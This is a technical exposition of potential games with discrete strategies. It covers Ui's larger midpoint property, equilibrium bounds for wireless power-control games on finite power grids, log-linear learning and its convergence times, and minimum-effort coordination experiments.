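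A potential has the larger midpoint property if, for every two profiles $x$ and $y$ at distance 2, the midpoint $z$ with the highest potential satisfies

$$P(z)\ \ge\ t\,P(x)+(1-t)\,P(y)\quad\text{for some } t \text{ strictly between 0 and 1.}$$

Equivalently, $P(z)$ is greater than the smaller of $P(x)$ and $P(y)$ if they differ, and at least their common value if they are equal. Ui proves that, under this condition, a profile is an equilibrium if and only if it maximises the potential.

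To see why, let $x$ be an equilibrium and $y$ any other profile. We walk from $x$ to $y$ one step at a time, always choosing the profile with the highest potential among those one step closer to $y$. The first step is a move by one player away from an equilibrium, so it doesn't raise the potential.

Suppose a later step is the first to raise the potential. Let $a$, $b$ and $c$ be the profiles before, at and after the turning point, so that $P(a)\ge P(b)<P(c)$. Every midpoint of $a$ and $c$ was available at the step to $b$, so $b$ is at least as good as the best midpoint. By the larger midpoint property, $P(b)$ is then above the lower of $P(a)$ and $P(c)$ if they differ, and at least their common value if they are equal. Both cases contradict $P(a)\ge P(b)<P(c)$, so the potential never rises along the walk, and $P(y)\le P(x)$.

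Ui's two-player game with levels 0 and 1 fails the test, as it must. The potential is 0 at (0, 0) and −1/6 at (1, 1), but only −1/2 at the better of their two midpoints. The game between the two transmitters with prices 0.2 and 0.25 also fails on {0, 2, 4}. Its potential is 0.709 at (2, 2) and 0.809 at (4, 0), but only 0.699 and 0.646 at their midpoints (2, 0) and (4, 2).

The transmitters' potential has the property when power levels are 1 apart. The potential is strictly concave in each player's own power, so the property can fail only for pairs of profiles that differ by moving one unit of power from one player to the other. Let $T$ be the total received power, including noise, which is the same for both profiles. Such a pair fails only if player 2 would lose by lowering its power one level and player 1 would lose by raising its power one level, which requires $T$ to be between 4.517 and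 4.521. With these levels $T$ is a whole number, so the property holds and (4, 0) is the only equilibrium.

The property is sufficient, but not necessary, for every pure equilibrium to maximise the potential. If two players each choose 0 or 1, and both receive 1 when they match and 0 otherwise, the pure equilibria (0, 0) and (1, 1) both maximise the potential. Their midpoints, (0, 1) and (1, 0), have a lower potential, so the property fails.

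### Why other kinds of discrete concavity are not enough

M♮-concavity, L♮-concavity and Miller's discrete concavity are not enough to recover the continuous guarantees, because their tests for a maximum include moves by several players at once, while a Nash equilibrium rules out only profitable moves by one player. For instance, Ui's potential on {0, 1} is discretely concave in Miller's sense, but the guarantees still fail.

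Nor does the larger midpoint property imply those kinds of concavity. In another of Ui's examples, player 1 has levels 0, 1 and 2, player 2 has levels 0 and 1, and the potential is

| | Player 2 at 0 | Player 2 at 1 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Player 1 at 0 | 10 | 2 |
| Player 1 at 1 | 2 | 1 |
| Player 1 at 2 | 1 | 0 |

The first column falls by 8 and then by 1, so the potential is not concave even in player 1's own level. It still has the larger midpoint property, because 2 is above the lower of 10 and 1. The property depends only on which profiles have higher potential, so any increasing transformation of the potential, such as its logarithm when the potential is positive, preserves it.

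The theorem also holds for best-response potentials, but it fails for the weaker pseudo-potentials. A player's strategies that maximise a pseudo-potential are best responses, but other best responses may not maximise it, so a game can have equilibria that aren't maximisers. Ui left open whether the larger midpoint property also implies that correlated equilibria are mixtures of maximisers, as Neyman's theorem shows for smooth concave potentials on intervals.

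### Using the property in wireless games

A sum of concave functions that each depend on one player's level always has the larger midpoint property. The potential in *Hybrid Centralized-Distributed Resource Allocation for Device-to-Device Communication Underlaying Cellular Networks* (Maghsudi and Stańczak, 2015) has this form. The paper studies pairs of devices that communicate directly on channels also used by a base station. The base station assigns the channels, and each transmitter then picks a power from a finite list. A transmitter's payoff is the logarithm of its SINR minus a price $c$ per unit of power, so the potential is again $\sum_k(\log p_k-cp_k)$, and every equilibrium maximises it.

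That conclusion does not require concavity, because each transmitter's best level maximises its own term of the sum, whatever the others do. In the paper's simulation the levels are 2 and 4, and going from 2 to 4 changes a transmitter's payoff by $\log2-2c$, which is positive if $c$ is below 0.347. A transmitter that knows the price $c$ can calculate this without measurements. Maghsudi and Stańczak instead have the transmitters learn the payoff of every profile by trial and error, and they note that this takes time at least exponential in the number of profiles.

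With the exact rate, $\log(1+\text{SINR})$, these links would generally have no exact potential to test.

*Robust Wireless Body Area Networks Coexistence* (2018) applies Ui's property to networks of body-worn sensors, which choose a data rate from a finite list and a power from an interval. The aim is to prove that the equilibrium is unique, which also requires the potential to have only one maximiser. The larger midpoint property doesn't guarantee this. Ui gives the example of a single player with three levels and potentials of 0, 1 and 1, where two levels maximise the potential.

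For two phones with fifteen power levels each, checking the property means comparing 782 pairs of profiles at distance 2, and it is simpler to check all 225 profiles for equilibria. The property is therefore most useful when one can prove it from a formula for any number of players.

### How much an equilibrium on a fine grid can lose

If the larger midpoint property fails, extra equilibria can persist however fine the grid is, as in Ui's game. But the proof for intervals nearly works on a fine grid, and the error is easy to bound.

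Suppose the potential is concave and differentiable on the intervals, and its second derivative in each player's own strategy is never below $-L$. Each list contains both ends of the interval, and neighbouring levels are at most $d$ apart. Let $x$ be an equilibrium on the lists and $x^*$ a maximiser on the intervals. If $x_i^*>x_i$, player $i$ has a next level up, at some distance $h\le d$. Moving there brings no gain, so

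$$0\ \ge\ P(x_i+h,x_{-i})-P(x)\ \ge\ h\,\frac{\partial P}{\partial x_i}(x)-\frac{Lh^2}{2},$$

and the derivative is at most $Lh/2\le Ld/2$. On an interval, it would be at most zero. If $x_i^*<x_i$, the same argument for a step down shows that the derivative is at least $-Ld/2$. By concavity,

$$P(x^*)-P(x)\ \le\ \sum_i\frac{\partial P}{\partial x_i}(x)\,(x_i^*-x_i)\ \le\ \frac{Ld}{2}\sum_i|x_i^*-x_i| .$$

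So halving the step halves the bound, even if the equilibrium gets no closer to the maximiser. If the potential also curves downwards by at least some $m>0$ in every direction, that distance shrinks with the step too, and for $n$ players the shortfall is at most $nL^2d^2/(2m)$.

The proof uses the curvature only over the step each player considers, so each player can have a separate $L$. For transmitters with prices 0.2 and 0.201 and 81 levels, this gives a bound of 0.0081 at (0, 4), where the true shortfall is 0.004. On {0, 2, 4}, with prices 0.2 and 0.25, the bound at (2, 2) is 0.30 and the true shortfall is 0.10. On {0, 4}, the bound at (0, 4) exceeds 8, which is too large to be useful.

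The bound applies only to the potential. The total payoff can still be far below its best value, as the example with prices 0.2 and 0.201 showed.

The unit used to measure the step also matters, because a step that looks small in decibels can be large in watts. With levels 1 dB apart, the step just below full power is about a fifth of the maximum in watts. With 2 dB steps, as in GSM, it is 37%. Measuring power in decibels doesn't avoid this problem when all transmitters share a receiver, because the logarithm of the total received power is not concave in the decibel values.

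### Equilibria many steps from the continuous one

An equilibrium on a fine grid may be nearly optimal and still be many grid steps from the maximiser. Suppose two players choose from $[-1,1]$ and both receive $1.9x_1x_2-x_1^2-x_2^2$. This payoff is strictly concave, and the only equilibrium on the interval is $(0,0)$. Each player's best response is 0.95 times the other player's choice.

If the interval is divided into steps of $d$ and both players are at $9d$, each would prefer $8.55d$, but the nearest level is $9d$. So $(9d,9d)$ is an equilibrium on every grid that contains it, and the same is true of $(kd,kd)$ for any whole number $k$ from −9 to 9.

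| Step | Farthest of these equilibria | Shortfall in potential | Bound |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0.1 | (0.9, 0.9) | 0.081 | 0.18 |
| 0.05 | (0.45, 0.45) | 0.020 | 0.045 |
| 0.01 | (0.09, 0.09) | 0.0008 | 0.0018 |

The number of equilibria doesn't fall as the grid gets finer. They move closer to (0, 0) because the steps get smaller.

A bound on the distance needs a limit on how strongly players react to each other. Suppose that changing the other players' strategies by at most $\delta$ changes a player's best response by at most $q\delta$, with $q<1$. With quadratic payoffs and evenly spaced levels, each player's equilibrium level is within $d/2$ of its best response on the interval. If the player farthest from the continuous equilibrium is $\delta$ away from it, then $\delta\le d/2+q\delta$, so

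$$\delta\le\frac{d}{2(1-q)} .$$

In the example $q=0.95$, which allows ten steps. The equilibrium is sure to be within one step if $q\le\tfrac12$, as in Ui's game.

### Two claims about rounding in practice

*Engineering Social Optimality via Utility Shaping in Non-Cooperative Games under Incomplete Information* (Smith, Dong and Yang, 2025) describes the power control in IEEE 802.15.8, a standard for direct communication between nearby devices. Each device measures its SINR, uses an S-shaped curve to predict the share $r$ of its packets that will arrive, and steps its power up or down a list of levels to meet a target share. A target for $r$ is a target for the SINR, so this is a form of target-SINR control.

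They also analyse a game with the payoff $-Cp^w+\log(1+r^v)$, where $w>1$ and $C$ and $v$ are positive. According to their proposition on discrete powers, if the list of power levels is fine enough, rounding the continuous equilibrium to the nearest level gives an equilibrium of the discrete game, and this equilibrium is unique once a rule settles ties.

The proof has several gaps. It requires each payoff to be strictly concave in the player's own power, and derives this partly from the concavity of $\log(1+r^v)$ in $r$. But for $v=2$, that function is convex for $r$ between 0 and 1. The S-shaped curve is also convex at low SINR.

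Even with strictly concave payoffs, the rest of the proposition doesn't follow. The proof uses single-peaked payoffs to establish existence on a list, but the ring of three links has such payoffs and no pure equilibrium on any grid with an odd number of steps. The proof also assumes that rounded best responses can settle only at the rounded continuous equilibrium, but the game with payoff $1.9x_1x_2-x_1^2-x_2^2$ has at least 19 profiles where they can settle at every small enough step. The claim of closeness to within one step is right for quadratic payoffs if an equilibrium exists and $q\le\tfrac12$, but the proposition doesn't require this.

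The 3% difference in packet reception mentioned earlier comes from a simulation of 80 sensors in the 2015 study *Approximating Nash Equilibrium Uniqueness of Power Control In Practical WSNs*. The simulated sensors received 81% of packets on average with continuous power, slightly more with 1 dB steps, and 86% at full power. A real test network could only run the rounded version. Its sensors received 86.8% of packets, compared with 96.1% at full power, and used about 11% less energy.

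These figures show that the rounded algorithm worked tolerably in that network, but they don't measure how close it came to an equilibrium or to the maximum of a potential. The study takes the sum of all the sensors' payoffs as an exact potential, as Smith and colleagues do for a related game. The sum is an exact potential only if a player's move leaves the others' total payoff unchanged. A sensor that raises its power interferes with reception elsewhere, so the sum isn't an exact potential here, and the uniqueness proof fails even for continuous power. The 3% is therefore not evidence for or against the grid-step bound, which requires an exact potential.

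### Log-linear learning

Players who always choose their best response can't leave an equilibrium, even a poor one. Log-linear learning lets them leave by making occasional mistakes, with costlier mistakes being rarer. In each round, one player chosen at random picks a new strategy while the others keep theirs. It picks strategy $s_i$ with probability

$$\frac{e^{u_i(s_i,s_{-i})/\tau}}{\sum_{s_i'}e^{u_i(s_i',s_{-i})/\tau}},$$

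where $\tau>0$ is the noise. With high noise the choice is almost uniform, and with low noise it is almost always a best response. Maddux, Ouhamma and Kamgarpour (2024), in *Finite-time convergence to an ε-efficient Nash equilibrium in potential games*, trace the rule to work by Blume in 1993.

In a finite game with an exact potential $P$, the share of time the players spend at profile $s$ tends to a value proportional to $e^{P(s)/\tau}$. If two profiles $s$ and $s'$ differ only in player $i$'s strategy, the probability of moving from $s$ to $s'$ divided by the probability of moving back is $e^{(u_i(s')-u_i(s))/\tau}$, because the two probabilities have the same denominator. By the definition of the potential, this equals $e^{(P(s')-P(s))/\tau}$. So if the players are at each profile with probability proportional to $e^{P/\tau}$, they move from $s$ to $s'$ as often as from $s'$ to $s$, and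 this distribution doesn't change over time. No other distribution stays unchanged, because the players can reach any profile from any other.

The table shows the result for the two transmitters with levels {0, 4}. Their equilibria are the maximiser (4, 0) and the poorer (0, 4). The last column gives the average number of rounds the players take to first reach (4, 0) from (0, 4).

| Noise | Time at (4, 0) | Time at (0, 4) | Time at the other two | Rounds to reach (4, 0) |
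| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0.2 | 66% | 24% | 10% | 14.5 |
| 0.1 | 87% | 12% | 1.4% | 37 |
| 0.05 | 98% | 1.8% | 0.03% | 283 |
| 0.025 | 99.97% | 0.03% | almost none | 19,400 |

Low noise makes the right equilibrium more likely in the long run but slows the escape from the wrong one. To get from (0, 4) to (4, 0), the players must pass through (4, 4) or (0, 0), and the easier route starts with player 1 accepting a loss of 0.212. The waiting time therefore grows roughly like $e^{0.212/\tau}$ as $\tau$ falls.

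Adding the level 2 lowers this barrier to 0.011. This is the largest loss on the way, and it occurs when player 2 goes from 4 to 2 or from 2 to 0. But several profiles now have a potential close to the maximum, so with a noise of 0.1 the players spend only 45% of their time at (4, 0). Reducing the noise to 0.02 raises this to 99%, and waits remain short because the noise is still larger than the barrier.

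The distribution proportional to $e^{P/\tau}$ also maximises the average potential plus $\tau$ times the entropy, a measure of spread that is at most $\log N$ for $N$ profiles. So the long-run average potential is at most $\tau\log N$ below the maximum. For two phones with fifteen levels each, $\log N$ is 5.4, and for ten such phones it is 27. With more players, the noise must be lower to guarantee a given average.

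### How long it takes

Maddux and colleagues give the first general bound on how long log-linear learning takes to bring the expected potential within $\varepsilon$ of its maximum. With payoffs between 0 and 1, $n$ players and $m\ge4$ strategies each, the bound is proportional to $n^2m^5e^{4/\tau}$, apart from logarithmic factors. The noise $\tau$ has to be low enough to reach the required accuracy, which makes the time exponential in the number of players. They point out that this is unavoidable for general potential games, because finding a profile that nearly maximises the potential is NP-hard.

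The bound is far too loose to predict running time. For two phones with fifteen levels each, an allowed shortfall of 0.1 and a best profile 0.05 ahead of a single runner-up, the formula gives more than $10^{290}$ rounds, although a computer that knew the payoffs would only have to compare 225 profiles. The bound does show that the time is finite and grows polynomially in $1/\varepsilon$, whereas some earlier bounds grew exponentially.

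Learning can be faster in games where players belong to a few groups and only the overall behaviour of each group matters. For these games, Borowski and Marden (2015), in *Fast Convergence in Semi-Anonymous Potential Games*, modify the learning rule so that it converges in time roughly linear in the number of players, even if players join and leave. Phones that send to one base station fit this description if they fall into a few classes with equal gains and prices within each class, but in practice distance alone makes the gains differ.

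### Why only one player may move

The formula $e^{P/\tau}$ requires players to revise one at a time. If two players both revise in every round, each reacting to the other's previous choice, their choices split into two separate chains, as they did under simultaneous best responses. In the long run, each player still uses each of its levels as often as under the one-at-a-time rule, but the two players' current choices are independent of each other.

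With the transmitters choosing powers from {0, 4} and a noise of 0.1, player 1 sends 88% of the time and player 2 is silent 87% of the time, whether they revise simultaneously or take turns. When they revise simultaneously, they are at (4, 0) only 77% of the time. They both send or both stay silent 22% of the time, compared with 1.4% when they take turns.

An exact potential matters too. Lin and colleagues show that in a game without one, the time spent at each profile still follows $e^{\phi/\tau}$ at high noise, up to an error of order $1/\tau^2$, where $\phi$ is a potential fitted to the game. The part of the payoffs that $\phi$ can't represent makes the players circulate through the profiles in a preferred direction. But high noise is of little use for selecting an equilibrium, because the players then spend similar amounts of time at every profile.

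Ali, Coucheney and Coupechoux show how a base station can organise the turns in *Distributed Learning in Noisy-Potential Games for Resource Allocation in D2D Networks*. In each time slot, the base station randomly picks one device and one trial combination of channel and power. The device uses its old combination in the first half of the slot and the trial one in the second. All devices on the affected channels report the data rates they measured. The base station then computes the chosen device's payoff in both halves, chooses between the two combinations by the log-linear formula, and sends the device the result in one bit.

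Each device's payoff is its marginal contribution to a network-wide objective, so that objective is the potential. Measured data rates are unreliable, so the devices average several samples. Ali and colleagues calculate how many samples are enough and prove that the network converges to the best allocation as the noise parameter $\tau$ decreases over time. If measurement errors are small enough, one sample suffices.

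Players who take turns improving their payoffs may still reach a good equilibrium without deliberate mistakes. In *Joint Cell Selection and Resource Allocation Games with Backhaul Constraints*, Ortín, Gállego and Canales (2025) give all players the same payoff, the sum of a logarithmic function of the users' data rates, and let them improve one at a time, trying low powers first. In 100 random networks with four access nodes, three channels and three power levels (zero, half and full), the average result was very close to the true optimum, although not every run reached it.

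### Minimum-effort experiments

In their 1996 paper, Monderer and Shapley raised the separate question of whether people tend towards the potential maximiser. They proposed the maximiser as a way to select one of several equilibria, and compared it with the results of experiments that Van Huyck, Battalio and Beil published in 1990.

In those experiments, groups of 14 to 16 people each chose an effort from 1 to 7. Everyone received 60 cents plus 20 cents times the lowest effort in the group, minus 10 cents times their own effort. Any common effort is an equilibrium, because a person who does more pays 10 cents per unit without raising the minimum, and a person who does less loses 20 cents per unit and saves only 10. Each person earns 1.30 dollars if all choose 7 and 70 cents if all choose 1.

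For $n$ players with efforts $x_i$, a reward of $a$ per unit of the minimum and a cost of $b$ per unit of own effort, an exact potential is

$$P=a\min_i x_i-b\sum_i x_i .$$

At a common effort $k$ this is $(a-nb)k$, which is highest at the lowest effort if $nb>a$ and at the highest effort if $nb<a$. With 15 people, $nb$ is 1.50 dollars and $a$ is 0.20 dollars, so the maximiser is the equilibrium with the lowest earnings, in which everyone chooses 1. Over ten rounds, the minimum in the groups fell to 1, and most people ended up choosing 1. When effort was free, so that $b=0$, most chose 7, which is again the maximiser.

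With two people, $nb$ equals $a$, so the potential is the same at every common effort and doesn't predict which one they will choose. In the experiments, most pairs who stayed together reached an effort of 7, while people who met a new partner each round didn't settle on a common effort.

Monderer and Shapley did not claim to explain the match and allowed that it might be a coincidence. Later evidence makes a coincidence less likely. *An Experimental Study of Costly Coordination* varied the cost of effort in games with random partners. Effort fell when the cost rose, although the cost changed neither the set of equilibria nor the predictions of theories in which people imitate others or play best responses. Average behaviour in the last rounds fitted the maximum of a "stochastic potential", which adds a term for noisy decisions to the usual potential.

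The minimum has a kink, so continuous effort levels wouldn't have removed the extra equilibria in these games, and the grid-step bound doesn't apply. Log-linear learning still works on a finite list of efforts, since it requires only an exact potential. With 15 people and low noise, it would lead them to the lowest effort.
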